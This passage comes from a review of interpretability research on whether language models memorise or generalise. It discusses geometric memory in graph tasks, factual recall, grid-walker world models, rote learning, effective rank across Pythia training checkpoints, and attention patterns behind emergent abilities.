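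This study examines shared units, not representational geometry. Two formats could use the same neurons but arrange numbers differently, or arrange numbers the same way but process them with different neurons. De Varda and colleagues say they cannot tell what computation the shared units carry out, so their results are not evidence for the helix over the heuristics.

They also did not control for how common each format is in training text. Sums in digits are surely far more common than sums in words, and most models are trained on more English than Spanish or Italian. The familiarity account would therefore predict much the same order of accuracy without reference to circuits. Familiarity could even explain the overlap, if a model learns to route number words to its arithmetic units only after training on enough of them.

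The frequency of a format cannot explain why a model solves one English problem and fails on another, so the results for individual problems are better evidence for the internal account. But those problems also differ in whether they have two or three numbers, whether they require carrying, and how common their numbers are. None of the five predictors in the regression measures these differences directly, so an easy or familiar problem might have both a higher loading and a better chance of success.

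In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose problems so that the model answered 80% correctly in each format. The circuit from any format then predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. The digit circuit is therefore not unique in predicting success, and the formats seem to share arithmetic units to different degrees. However, formats with equal accuracy may not be equally familiar. Two of the 13 models are from the OLMo family, whose developers publish their training text. Counting the sums written in each format in that text would show whether overlap still predicts accuracy after controlling for exposure.

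## Models trained from scratch on known data

Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly which sums were in Claude's training data. Even for GPT-J, whose training text is public, finding every paraphrase of an item is impractical. Researchers who write the training data themselves avoid this problem. They know how often each item appeared, and they can leave out any combination or retrain the same network with one thing changed. However, the networks are usually small and the data artificial, so the results show what can happen in such a network but not how often it happens in a commercial model.

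### A lookup table or a map

A network can store a list of facts in at least two ways. It can give each item an arbitrary vector and store the links between items in a separate weight matrix, which works like a lookup table. Or it can arrange the vectors so that linked items lie close together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call the first associative memory and the second geometric memory.

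They compared the two using graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In their main task, several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. A small version has a centre R and three paths, A1–A2–A3, B1–B2–B3 and C1–C2–C3. The network learns every link as a pair, such as C2 and C3, in both directions. It also learns to name the first node after the centre when given the end of a path, such as A1 for A3. Its training includes this question for A3 and B3 but not for C3, so no training example contains both C1 and C3.

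In the simplest associative memory, the score of node v given node u is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all links (a, b).

Φ(u) is the vector for u. If all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, C3 scores 1 with C2 because they are linked, but it scores 0 with C1, the same as with A1 and B1. To find the answer, the network would have to look up C3's neighbour C2 and then C2's neighbour C1, without writing down the intermediate step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this chain of lookups should be very hard to learn when training rewards only the final answer, because a nearly correct chain is rewarded no more than a wrong one. They call this an intuition, not a proof.

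In a geometric memory, the score is just Φ(u)·Φ(v). One natural arrangement comes from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. Apart from a constant one, its smoothest eigenvectors give the nodes coordinates that change as little as possible between linked nodes. For the small graph, the two smoothest put R at the origin and the three paths at 120 degrees to each other. The nodes on each path are 0.43, 0.78 and 0.97 from the origin. C3 and C1 lie in the same direction, so their score is 0.97 × 0.43 = 0.42. The angle between C3 and A1 is 120 degrees, so their score is 0.42 × (−0.5) = −0.21.

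| Possible answer for C3 | Score in the lookup table | Score on the map |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −0.21 |
| B1 | 0 | −0.21 |
| C1 | 0 | 0.42 |

The map gives the right answer in one step, although no training example paired C1 with C3. C1 and C3 are both linked to C2, and fitting those two links moves them to the same side of the centre.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of up to 10 links. They trained transformers and Mamba networks, which have a different design, on every link and on questions about 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, the networks named the first node with up to 100% accuracy. When the researchers put a graph in the prompt instead of training the networks on it, the networks failed at the same task even for tiny graphs.

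The vectors had the predicted arrangement, with the first and last nodes of a path closer to each other than to those of other paths. This held even in networks trained only on the links. After further training on some of the path questions, those networks also did well on unseen paths. But networks whose node vectors were frozen at random values failed to learn the chained lookup. This is good evidence for the geometric account, because the pair C1 and C3 has a count of zero whether or not the vectors are frozen.

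A defender of familiarity could correctly reply that every link on the path was in the training data, and that a measure that followed chains of links would count C1 and C3 as related. This makes the result another case of mediation, because the training pairs produce an arrangement that supplies an answer found in none of them.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why the map forms. Their networks had room for a lookup table, and on small graphs a table formed after two training steps, while the map took about 100. The table also takes little more information to describe than the map, at least for graphs with few links per node. In a simpler two-layer network, they found that training gradually filters out all but the smoothest eigenvectors, but that kind of network has no real lookup table as an alternative to the map. They suspect the map was less tidy in transformers because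 a lookup table was mixed in with it. They tested only a few kinds of graph, and they note that attempts to find similar unspoken reasoning in ordinary language have had mixed results.

### Thousands of random facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied facts with no pattern, unlike the links in a graph, which form paths. They invented 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, analogous to birthplace or occupation, and assigned the answers at random. One fact gives essentially no help with another, so a network can reliably answer a question only if its training data included the relevant fact.

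A one-layer transformer can provably store all the facts by writing the answers into each subject's vector. For example, if London is (1, 0) and physicist is (0, 1), a physicist born in London gets the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), with the birthplace in the first two positions and the occupation in the last two. The rest of the network only has to read the part that answers the question. For N subjects and R relations, this method needs a number of dimensions proportional to R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed number of dimensions instead of doubling them.

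Trained networks behaved much as the proof suggested. When they could adjust the subjects' vectors, they memorised every fact for every number of relations tested, as long as the vectors had at least 128 dimensions. As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the vectors at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network, which then needed at least 512 dimensions with 16 relations. Both thresholds are approximate because the researchers tried only six sizes. In a separate test with eight relations and a middle layer of fixed width, the dimension needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the vectors were frozen, but only with the logarithm of that number when they were adjustable.

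Freezing 4,096 vectors of 128 dimensions removes more than half a million trainable numbers, so some of the difference in the control may reflect lost storage. The control therefore does not show that geometry stores facts in less space overall. A second experiment gives better evidence of how the network works. The researchers invented new random facts, calculated new subject vectors to encode them, and left the rest of the trained network unchanged. The network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. It had evidently learned how to read an answer from a vector, and the vectors contained the facts.

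The mistakes also differed. When the vectors had too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. At about 57% accuracy, this kind of mistake made up 39% of errors in frozen networks, compared with 84% when the vectors were adjustable.

In these results, every correct answer depended on the model having seen that exact fact, yet the vectors were highly organised. Organised geometry can therefore be a way of memorising, and finding it inside a model does not show that the model can handle anything new. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of five pretrained language models. The probes could often recover real facts about people, films and buildings, and worked best in the middle and later layers. They note that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

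### Boards, grids and orbits

Unlike random facts, lists of game moves or planetary positions come from a world with rules. Othello-GPT gave early evidence that a network's geometry can reflect such a world, because editing its representation of the board changed its moves to match. But Othello is complicated, and it's hard to work out which statistical feature of the move lists led the network to represent the board as it did.

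*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a world simple enough to calculate this. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, moves one square at a time and must be back after 20 moves. It takes a random route from all those that meet this condition. A small transformer sees up to eight moves as it learns to predict the next one. The correct probability of each move is

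P(move) = ¼ (1 + μΔu)(1 + νΔv),

where μ = −(x + y)/τ, ν = −(x − y)/τ, and τ is the number of moves left. Δu and Δv are the changes that the move makes to x + y and x − y.

Suppose the walker is two squares right of the centre with 12 moves remaining. Then μ and ν are both −1/6. A move to the left lowers both x + y and x − y by 1, so its probability is ¼ × (7/6)², or 34%. A move to the right has a probability of 17%, and moves up and down have 24% each.

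Predicting all the walker's remaining moves requires its position and the number of moves left, but its position alone can be enough to predict the next move. At the centre, each direction has a probability of 25% whether 18 moves are left or 12, so a network trained only to predict the next move could treat the two cases alike.

The transformers kept more information than that. Just after the attention layer, probes could recover the walker's coordinates divided by the number of moves so far, and the logarithm of that number. Later layers converted this map into next-move probabilities. The researchers also trained networks on versions with two possible destinations or with obstacles. The early map was nearly identical across versions, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1, while the later layers differed much more.

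Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running summary, predicted the moves equally well without forming the map as a separate stage. Networks trained on the same data can therefore reach the same accuracy with different geometries, as did the networks that learned to add on a clock. This also shows that the task does not require a clean map formed in a separate stage.

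The study provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Only 65,536 sequences of eight moves are possible, and the researchers drew the training data from all the permitted ones. They say that their accuracy check does not measure generalisation.

A model may also predict accurately without the structure a physicist would look for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they trained it further on new physics problems, it did not apply Newton's laws. They concluded that it behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb specific to the original task. This is less surprising given the grid walkers. A planet's next position follows closely from its last few, so a network can predict it without representing the force. The network may still have contained a usable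 description of the forces, which the further training did not draw on.

The Othello-GPT and orbit model experiments test different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Representing the board helps Othello-GPT with every prediction, because whether a move is legal depends directly on who owns which discs. Learning a general law helps the orbit model only if it improves predictions that simpler rules already make well.

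### Turning memorisation up

Most studies measure memorisation after training is over. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, made it something they could vary, by training models on a mixture of two objectives:

loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss.

The sharpened loss divides the model's scores by 0.1 before converting them into probabilities. If the correct token scores 1 and its only rival scores 2, the standard method gives the correct token a probability of 27%, while the sharpened one gives it less than 0.01%. The sharpened loss therefore penalises this near miss far more heavily. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and higher values put more pressure on the model to fit its training text.

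Zhang and Emami instead say that sharpening reinforces predictions the model is already fairly confident in. Their formula makes this doubtful. If the correct token is one point ahead instead of one point behind, the sharpened loss is close to zero and hardly changes the model. Most of the additional effect must therefore come from training tokens that the model has not yet learned to rank first.

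They took questions from five benchmarks, including tests of school science and physical common sense. For each benchmark, they added 50 questions with their answers to the training data and held back another 950. They trained each of six models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, at six values of α. Accuracy on the added questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The slopes ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, where a slope of 0.2 means that accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points from the lowest α to the highest. The largest model had an average slope of 0.21, about twice that of the smallest. Accuracy on the held-back questions hardly changed.

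Training can therefore increase a model's memorisation of particular questions without much improving its answers to others, even when the model, the data and the rest of the training procedure stay the same. But raising α only adds memorisation. A model with α at 0 has already memorised some of its training text, and Zhang and Emami stress that they do not control this baseline. Their results suggest that extra memorisation does little for new questions of this kind, but can't show how much success on those questions depends on the memorisation that ordinary training produces.

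In other circumstances, memorising more leads to better generalisation. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) started with pretrained models, so only the facts they added were known data. For each of five relations, they invented 100 pairs of names, such as Gene Finley and his mother, Cody Ross. They first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to repeat the pairs with a meaningless token in place of the relation. After 20 passes, it answered ordinary questions about the pairs with an average accuracy of 0.36. They then trained it for one more pass on 50 of the pairs with a single real wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its accuracy on the pairs left out of this stage was 0.76.

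The model had memorised all 100 pairs in the first stage, so those facts were new only to the second. It learned that an ordinary question called for the same information as the meaningless token, and it applied this to facts it had already stored, rather than working out who anyone's mother was.

More rote learning in the first stage made the second stage more effective. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on facts about authors, three passes of rote learning followed by the short second stage gave an accuracy of 0.35 on newly worded questions. With ten passes of rote learning, accuracy was 0.98. In the second stage, training on only one fact in one wording for eight passes was enough to reach about 0.75.

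Exposure and generalisation rose together here, so it is hard to treat them as alternatives. Wu and colleagues also report that the hidden states for the meaningless token moved closer to those for the real questions during the second stage. The geometric account predicts this movement, although the movement could accompany the new ability without causing it. The models had also learned a good deal in pretraining, including something about the word "mother", from text the researchers did not choose.

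### Familiar strings and held-out strings

To separate memorisation from generalisation throughout training, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, calculated how well a network could do if it knew the rules perfectly but remembered no examples. They invented a language with 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories. A grammatical string has one token from each of categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a token from category U at the beginning or the end. They trained the networks on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences and tested them on others.

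A network that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 tokens the same probability, so encoding a six-token string takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A network that has learned the rules perfectly spreads its probability evenly over the 2 million grammatical strings, so encoding one takes log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. The difference, −14.51 bits, is the perfect-generalisation baseline. A network that uses fewer than 20.93 bits on familiar strings must have retained information about which strings were in its training data.

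Early in training, the scores for familiar and held-out strings fell together towards the baseline in all three transformers. The smallest model's scores stayed close to the baseline. The two larger models' scores later fell below it on familiar strings and worsened on held-out strings. Near the end of training, the largest model gave almost every familiar string in the sample a higher probability than the held-out strings.

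Memorisation could help these networks only slightly. Half of all grammatical strings were in the training data, so a network that memorised exactly which ones would reduce its loss by only one bit per string on average. But there is no limit to how high its loss can be on strings it wrongly treats as impossible.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks form categories from the start and memorise later. The early scores rule out memorisation of whole strings, because the held-out strings improved as much as the familiar ones, but they don't show that the networks had formed categories. Each pair of neighbouring tokens, such as a particular A followed by a particular B, occurred in about 500 of the training sequences. A table recording only how often each token followed every other token would also encode the held-out strings in about 20.93 bits, without representing what the ten A tokens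 have in common.

Wang and colleagues tested the geometry more directly with a second invented language, in which tokens from category N always follow tokens from category M, and Q tokens always follow P tokens. They averaged the vectors of all the M tokens and, separately, of all the P tokens, then gave the networks artificial vectors from points along the line between the two averages. Early in training, the networks came to predict N near the M end and Q near the P end, with a smooth change in between. A table of tokens could not make these predictions, because the artificial vectors do not belong to any token.

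In the largest network, this pattern had formed by step 300 and later disappeared. By the end of training, the network no longer predicted N even when given the average of the M vectors. It still gave N a high probability after real M tokens, although a lower one than before, so it did not need the orderly region to do this by then. Memorized pairs could explain the result, since each M token had occurred in training with about 40 of the 50 N tokens.

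The collapse may not occur in large language models. The network that showed a complete collapse trained on the same 8,000 sequences about 4,000 times, with no penalty on large weights, whereas developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or twice. The order of events also varies. The networks that learned addition on a clock memorised first and generalised later, and in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments on small graphs, the lookup table formed before the map.

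### Memorisers that look abstract

If the order varies so much, it's risky to infer how a model learns from what it appears to learn first. Jian and Manning (2026) made such an inference about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They tracked its next-word predictions for classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving ("give", "sell") and verbs of motion ("go", "walk"). Its predictions for these two classes became distinguishable about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within the same class. A simple method based on counting words showed the opposite order, and Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstract classes before it learns how individual verbs differ.

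Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a pure memoriser can produce either order. Their learner keeps separate counts for each verb and never passes information from one verb to another, so it has no way to represent a class. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability that token t comes next as

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + kV),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 tokens. The number k determines how strongly the learner holds on to its initial assumption that all tokens are equally likely.

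After the learner has seen a verb once, its estimate for the token that followed rises from 0.1% to 1.01/11, or about 9%, if k is 0.01. Verbs that happened to be followed by different tokens then look very different. If k is 1, the estimate rises only to 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, and the verbs still look much alike.

| k | Classes appear first | Single verbs appear first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
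| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

The figures are shares of simulated runs. In the rest, both signs appeared at the same checkpoint or at least one never appeared. In a version of the learner without random variation, classes came first in 85% of runs.

Classes count as learned before single verbs because of how Jian and Manning defined the two events. They counted classes as learned once enough verbs were reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances. They counted single verbs as learned only when the average distance within a class exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.01. If all distances within a class are about 0.004 and all distances between classes are about 0.005, the classes count as learned but the single verbs do not. A cautious memoriser goes through this stage because verbs in a class are followed by many of the same tokens,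 which gradually bring the verbs' separate counts closer together.

The order of events therefore no longer supports the claim that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. The contrast with the counting method doesn't support it either, because a larger k would reverse that method's order. Houghton and Kapatsinski do not conclude that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and they leave open the possibility that it learns classes first. Their simulations use invented verbs and only two classes, so they show that the test can mislead but not how GPT-2 passed it.

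They also question whether the two kinds of knowledge are separable in a network that spreads its knowledge over many weights. Some of the features that distinguish the predictions for "give" are shared with the predictions for "sell", a verb of the same class. A network that learns to predict what follows "give" therefore also learns something about that class, and the geometry of its hidden states can reflect the class without the network storing it as a separate item.

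The objection does not apply to every result from known data. A learner that keeps separate counts for each item cannot name C1 when given C3, because neither item's counts include the other. To show that a model has learned more than its separate examples, researchers need a question like this one, which a learner cannot answer from separate counts alone.

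## Training checkpoints and the onset of abilities

Some small networks memorise their training data first and generalise later, while others do the reverse. For models trained on ordinary text, researchers can look for the order of events by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If the geometric account is correct, the hidden states should take on the right arrangement before the ability appears or at the same time.

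Most of this work uses the Pythia models. Their developers saved 11 checkpoints up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000, according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Each step covers about two million tokens, so consecutive late checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart. Any change that happens within one of these intervals looks sudden, and two changes within the same interval look simultaneous.

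### Counting the directions in use

A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, but the states for different inputs may vary mostly along a few directions. Effective rank estimates how many directions they use. Researchers put the states for many inputs into a matrix, one per row, and compute its singular values, which measure how far the states extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They divide each singular value by the total to get its share p_i, and then compute

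effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The part in brackets is the entropy of the shares. Two directions with shares of 0.5 each give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4 because the states lie mostly along the first direction.

Some researchers instead use the variance along each direction, which is proportional to the square of the singular value. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 then become about 0.99 and 0.01, and the effective rank falls to 1.07. Values from studies that use different versions are therefore not comparable, although a sharp fall in one version will usually appear in the other.

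### Three phases of pre-training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues used the variance version of effective rank. They ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models and took the last layer's hidden state for the final token of each text. The models' loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but the effective rank of these hidden states fell, rose and fell again.

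| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Drops sharply | The learning rate was still rising |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions came to match short strings in the training text; accuracy on SciQ rose |
| Compression | Falls again | The match levelled off; SciQ kept rising and TriviaQA made most of its gains |

Three is not a fixed number, since OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression later in its training.

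Li and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing each model with a predictor that looks up the training text. For each token, the predictor finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and counts what follows it. The rank correlation between the predictor's probabilities and the model's on TriviaQA peaked near the end of the expansion phase in Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then stayed level or fell slightly.

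Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the correlation stopped growing. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short strings while their states expand, and learn to combine information over longer stretches of text while their states contract.

This does not show a change from memorising to generalising. The corpus studies linked success on TriviaQA to the number of relevant documents in the training text. A model that learns Dante's birthplace from text that mentions Dante and Florence twenty words apart has still memorised it, but the lookup predictor would miss this because it mostly relies on short and medium-length runs of words. Scoring may also explain some of the sudden rise, because a model has to produce its own answer on TriviaQA but only has to choose one on SciQ.

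Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple model with one layer of features and one layer that sorts them into classes. All three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since a few tokens make up much of any text and the vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. The frequency of tokens in the training text may therefore help produce the phases, in which case the geometry results partly from exposure.

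A higher effective rank is not consistently a good or bad sign. Instruction tuning raised effective rank, and the models did better on examples like the tuning data but worse on others. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered effective rank, and the models' answers became less varied.

### Collapse and recovery before an ability appears

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested whether the geometry changes before a particular ability appears, which Li and colleagues had not done. Billa trained six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing numbers, telling whether a row of bits has an odd or even number of ones, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task,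 level and model. Billa counted a task as acquired once accuracy was at least 50% for three checkpoints in a row, which happened in 142 combinations.

For every task and model size, the effective rank of the hidden states dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Accuracy on addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic usually rose later. The smallest model, for example, learned to add two-digit numbers at step 5,700. Effective rank fell most in the layers closest to the output. On modular arithmetic, its lowest value in the 25-million-parameter model was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

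Billa suggests that last-layer values of about 2 on this task reflect the two dimensions of a circle. This is doubtful, because the models reached the low point well before they could solve most of the problems. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed also needed five circles, not one, to distinguish the right answer clearly from the others.

Billa compared five measures in the smallest model by checking whether each one's characteristic change came before acquisition in eight hard cases:

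| Measure | What it describes | Came first |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Directions the hidden states use | 8 of 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8, but noisy |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety in the changes that training examples call for | 8 of 8, but noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | Another measure of that variety | 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the loss near the current weights | No distinct change |

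Billa concludes that only effective rank is a reliable precursor. Its early values separated hard tasks from easy ones in 93% of comparisons, but within each group they predicted the order in which tasks were learned no better than chance.

The perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Billa classed tasks as easy or hard by how early in training the models learned them. The collapse ended within about 1,000 steps, and hard tasks typically took thousands to learn, so almost anything that happens at the very start of training would come before the models learned them.

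The result also depends on how we score the ability. Billa repeated the comparison with a continuous score, the log-probability of the correct answer, and recorded when this score was halfway from its first value to its last. The table shows how often the effective rank reached its lowest point before each event on hard tasks.

| Parameters | Before the continuous score was halfway | Before accuracy reached 50% |
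|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 89% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 33% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 33% | 89% |
| 85 million | 22% | 89% |

Billa replies that a model at the halfway point still gets at most 15% of answers right, so it cannot yet do the task. That is a reasonable definition of an ability. But in the larger models, the answers had usually improved a good deal before the geometric collapse reached its lowest point, so the behaviour began to change before the geometry had finished changing.

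Billa also trained probes on the hidden states and reports that they could extract correct answers before the models could give them. Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Just before the smallest model learned to multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers, it got 44% of the answers right, while the probe scored 76%. But the model was scored on whole answers and the probe on single digits. Most of these answers have three digits, and 0.76³ is 0.44, so the probe may have found no more than the model was already using. The gap is harder to dismiss for copying five digits, where the probe's 81% per digit corresponds to about 35% of whole answers and the model got none right.

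The most informative result comes from Billa's tests of two Pythia models on logical deduction problems, which ask for the order of several items. The model with 2.8 billion parameters solved none of them up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The effective rank of its hidden states on these problems had fallen to 7.8 by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa counts this as a precursor that came about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared.

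The effective rank of the model with 410 million parameters also collapsed, falling to 6.8 at step 32, and recovered by step 1,000, but the model's accuracy never exceeded 28% and later dropped to 4%. Collapse and recovery are therefore not enough to produce the ability, and the first 1,000 steps gave little basis for predicting that one model would succeed and the other would fail.

### Why an earlier change may not be the cause

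A change that comes before an ability may help cause it, may be an early effect of something else that later produces it, or may be unrelated to it.

One possible common cause is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it at the start of training and then lower it gradually. The collapse that Li and colleagues found coincided with the rise. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech, and measured how much the probes' directions changed between checkpoints. They changed most around step 2,000, when Pythia's learning rate stopped rising, and changed less as the rate fell. A schedule that moves the weights most at the beginning could produce large early changes in geometry whether or not any later ability needs them.

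An early sign of trouble in a training run may be of little use for prediction. Van der Wal and colleagues studied ten runs at 410 million parameters, two of which ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics computed from the weights of those two runs diverged from the other runs' long before accuracy fell, but the researchers still needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

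To test whether the collapse is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it and see whether the ability still appeared. Billa tried something close to this by freezing one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed the model's ability to add three-digit numbers by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made this ability appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed it.

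The model without a frozen layer took 19,500 steps to learn this task, whereas a model of the same size in the main experiment took 7,500, so ordinary differences between runs may be as large as the supposed effect. Freezing a layer also stops it from learning anything else during that time, so a delay would not show that the collapse itself was needed. Billa accepts that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence.

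### Geometry organised for prediction

Effective rank counts directions without regard to how the model uses them. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for every token. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) tested whether distances between hidden states align more closely with the directions this matrix uses than with random sets of the same number of directions.

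Hidden states aligned with the directions the unembedding reads in all ten models tested, seven of them from the Pythia family. At its strongest layer, the alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random level. During training, the late layers gradually lost the alignment in models whose hidden states have at most 1,024 dimensions, while models with 2,048 or more kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from those the unembedding reads. Removing these directions restored the alignment, so the useful arrangement was still present in the remaining directions.

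The geometric account depends on a difference in geometry between small and large models, because emergent abilities are those that small models lack. However, the small models' loss kept falling as the alignment weakened, so better prediction did not require the alignment. The finding also concerns prediction in general, not the onset of any particular ability.

The claim about scale is less secure than it was in May. In November, Xu rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), dropping the comparison of small and large models from the main text and leaving to future work the task of tracking the geometry during training.

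The new version gives a different reason for caution about measuring geometry by distance. Suppose a model is continuing "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising one word's score by 0.5 and lowering the other's by 0.5 changes the split to 73% and 27%. Making the same change to two words with almost no probability hardly affects the prediction, although the scores move just as far.

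Xu altered the last hidden state along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it affected the prediction several times as much. Effective rank also weights directions by size rather than by their effect on the prediction, so it could miss a small change in the hidden states that decides which answer a model gives.

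### Abilities that arrive at random

The strongest causal evidence from checkpoints concerns a different part of the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The study looked for the first checkpoint at which a model's most likely next token for a given prompt was correct. The tasks included copying a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

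Models of the same size acquired the abilities at very different times. Some small models never learned to copy the string, while all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues tracked a continuous score, the probability of the correct token, which also jumped between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't explain the jump, although the rise could have been more gradual within the 1,000 steps between checkpoints.

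Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the models' starting weights, but Van der Wal and colleagues, who produced the additional runs, report that each seed also changed how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. Although all the runs used the same collection of text, by step 20,000, for example, two runs had trained on different parts of it. The order of the text could therefore explain some of the variation in timing. Exposure is much less able to explain why one small model could copy the string at the end of training and another could not, since by then both had trained on the same collection, like the runs that Zhao and colleagues compared.

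To find out what the models had lacked, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one before it. They focused on attention heads, each of which computes

output = S × V,

where S is a table of weights for how much each token takes from each earlier one, and V is the information available to take. The researchers ran the same prompt through both checkpoints, then replaced S in the earlier one with S from the later one. They left the earlier checkpoint's own V and all its weights unchanged.

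Patching up to 16 heads in this way recovered most of the missing performance, and patching more heads generally recovered more. In one example, where the right answer was "Mary", the last token took much of its information from "John" before the ability appeared. Afterwards, one of the heads directed it mostly to "Mary". The earlier checkpoint could evidently produce the right answer once its attention was directed to the right tokens.

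However, the patch gives the model a lot of help. On a copying task, a table that directs the last token to the word it should copy nearly gives away the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, different copying prompts tended to involve the same heads, with an average overlap of 0.23 compared with 0.05 by chance. But the ability to copy appeared at different times for different prompts.

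Baherwani and colleagues obtained cleaner evidence from small models trained on artificial data. Each model read a row of 16 bits and had to produce a second row, each bit of which depended on a fixed set of bits in the first. When each output bit depended on eight input bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the relevant bits during training, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. The training data contained the same kind of examples in both cases, so the obstacle was learning which input bits to attend to.

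They also found that training on text with no resemblance to the task can help. They trained 160-million-parameter models on sequences of matching brackets or on patterns from cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. When later trained on ordinary web text, these models tended to learn to repeat text from the prompt earlier than models trained only on web text. They showed no consistent gain in continuing a pattern such as a numbered list. The results are preliminary because they come from only four seeds, but an account based on similar wording would not predict the earlier learning of repetition, since brackets and cell patterns contain no words.

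Copying and repetition are simple forms of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tracked in-context learning across the training checkpoints of the whole Pythia family and examined the models' hidden states. They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond recalling the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm, which would apply the same rule to any tokens. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that a model could copy one string at a checkpoint where it still failed to copy another.

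The bottleneck in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments is an attention pattern, which is part of a model's circuits rather than its representational geometry. The two are connected, because a head computes each weight in S from the dot product of two vectors, one derived from the token that receives information and one from the token that supplies it. On the geometric account, the right pattern could appear when the hidden states reach an arrangement in which the right tokens match. Alternatively, the learned weights that turn the states into those vectors could have changed while the states stayed much the same. Patching S bypasses both steps, so it does not show which one limited the earlier checkpoint. Researchers could test them separately by giving the earlier checkpoint the later one's hidden states while keeping its own learned attention weights, and then doing the reverse.

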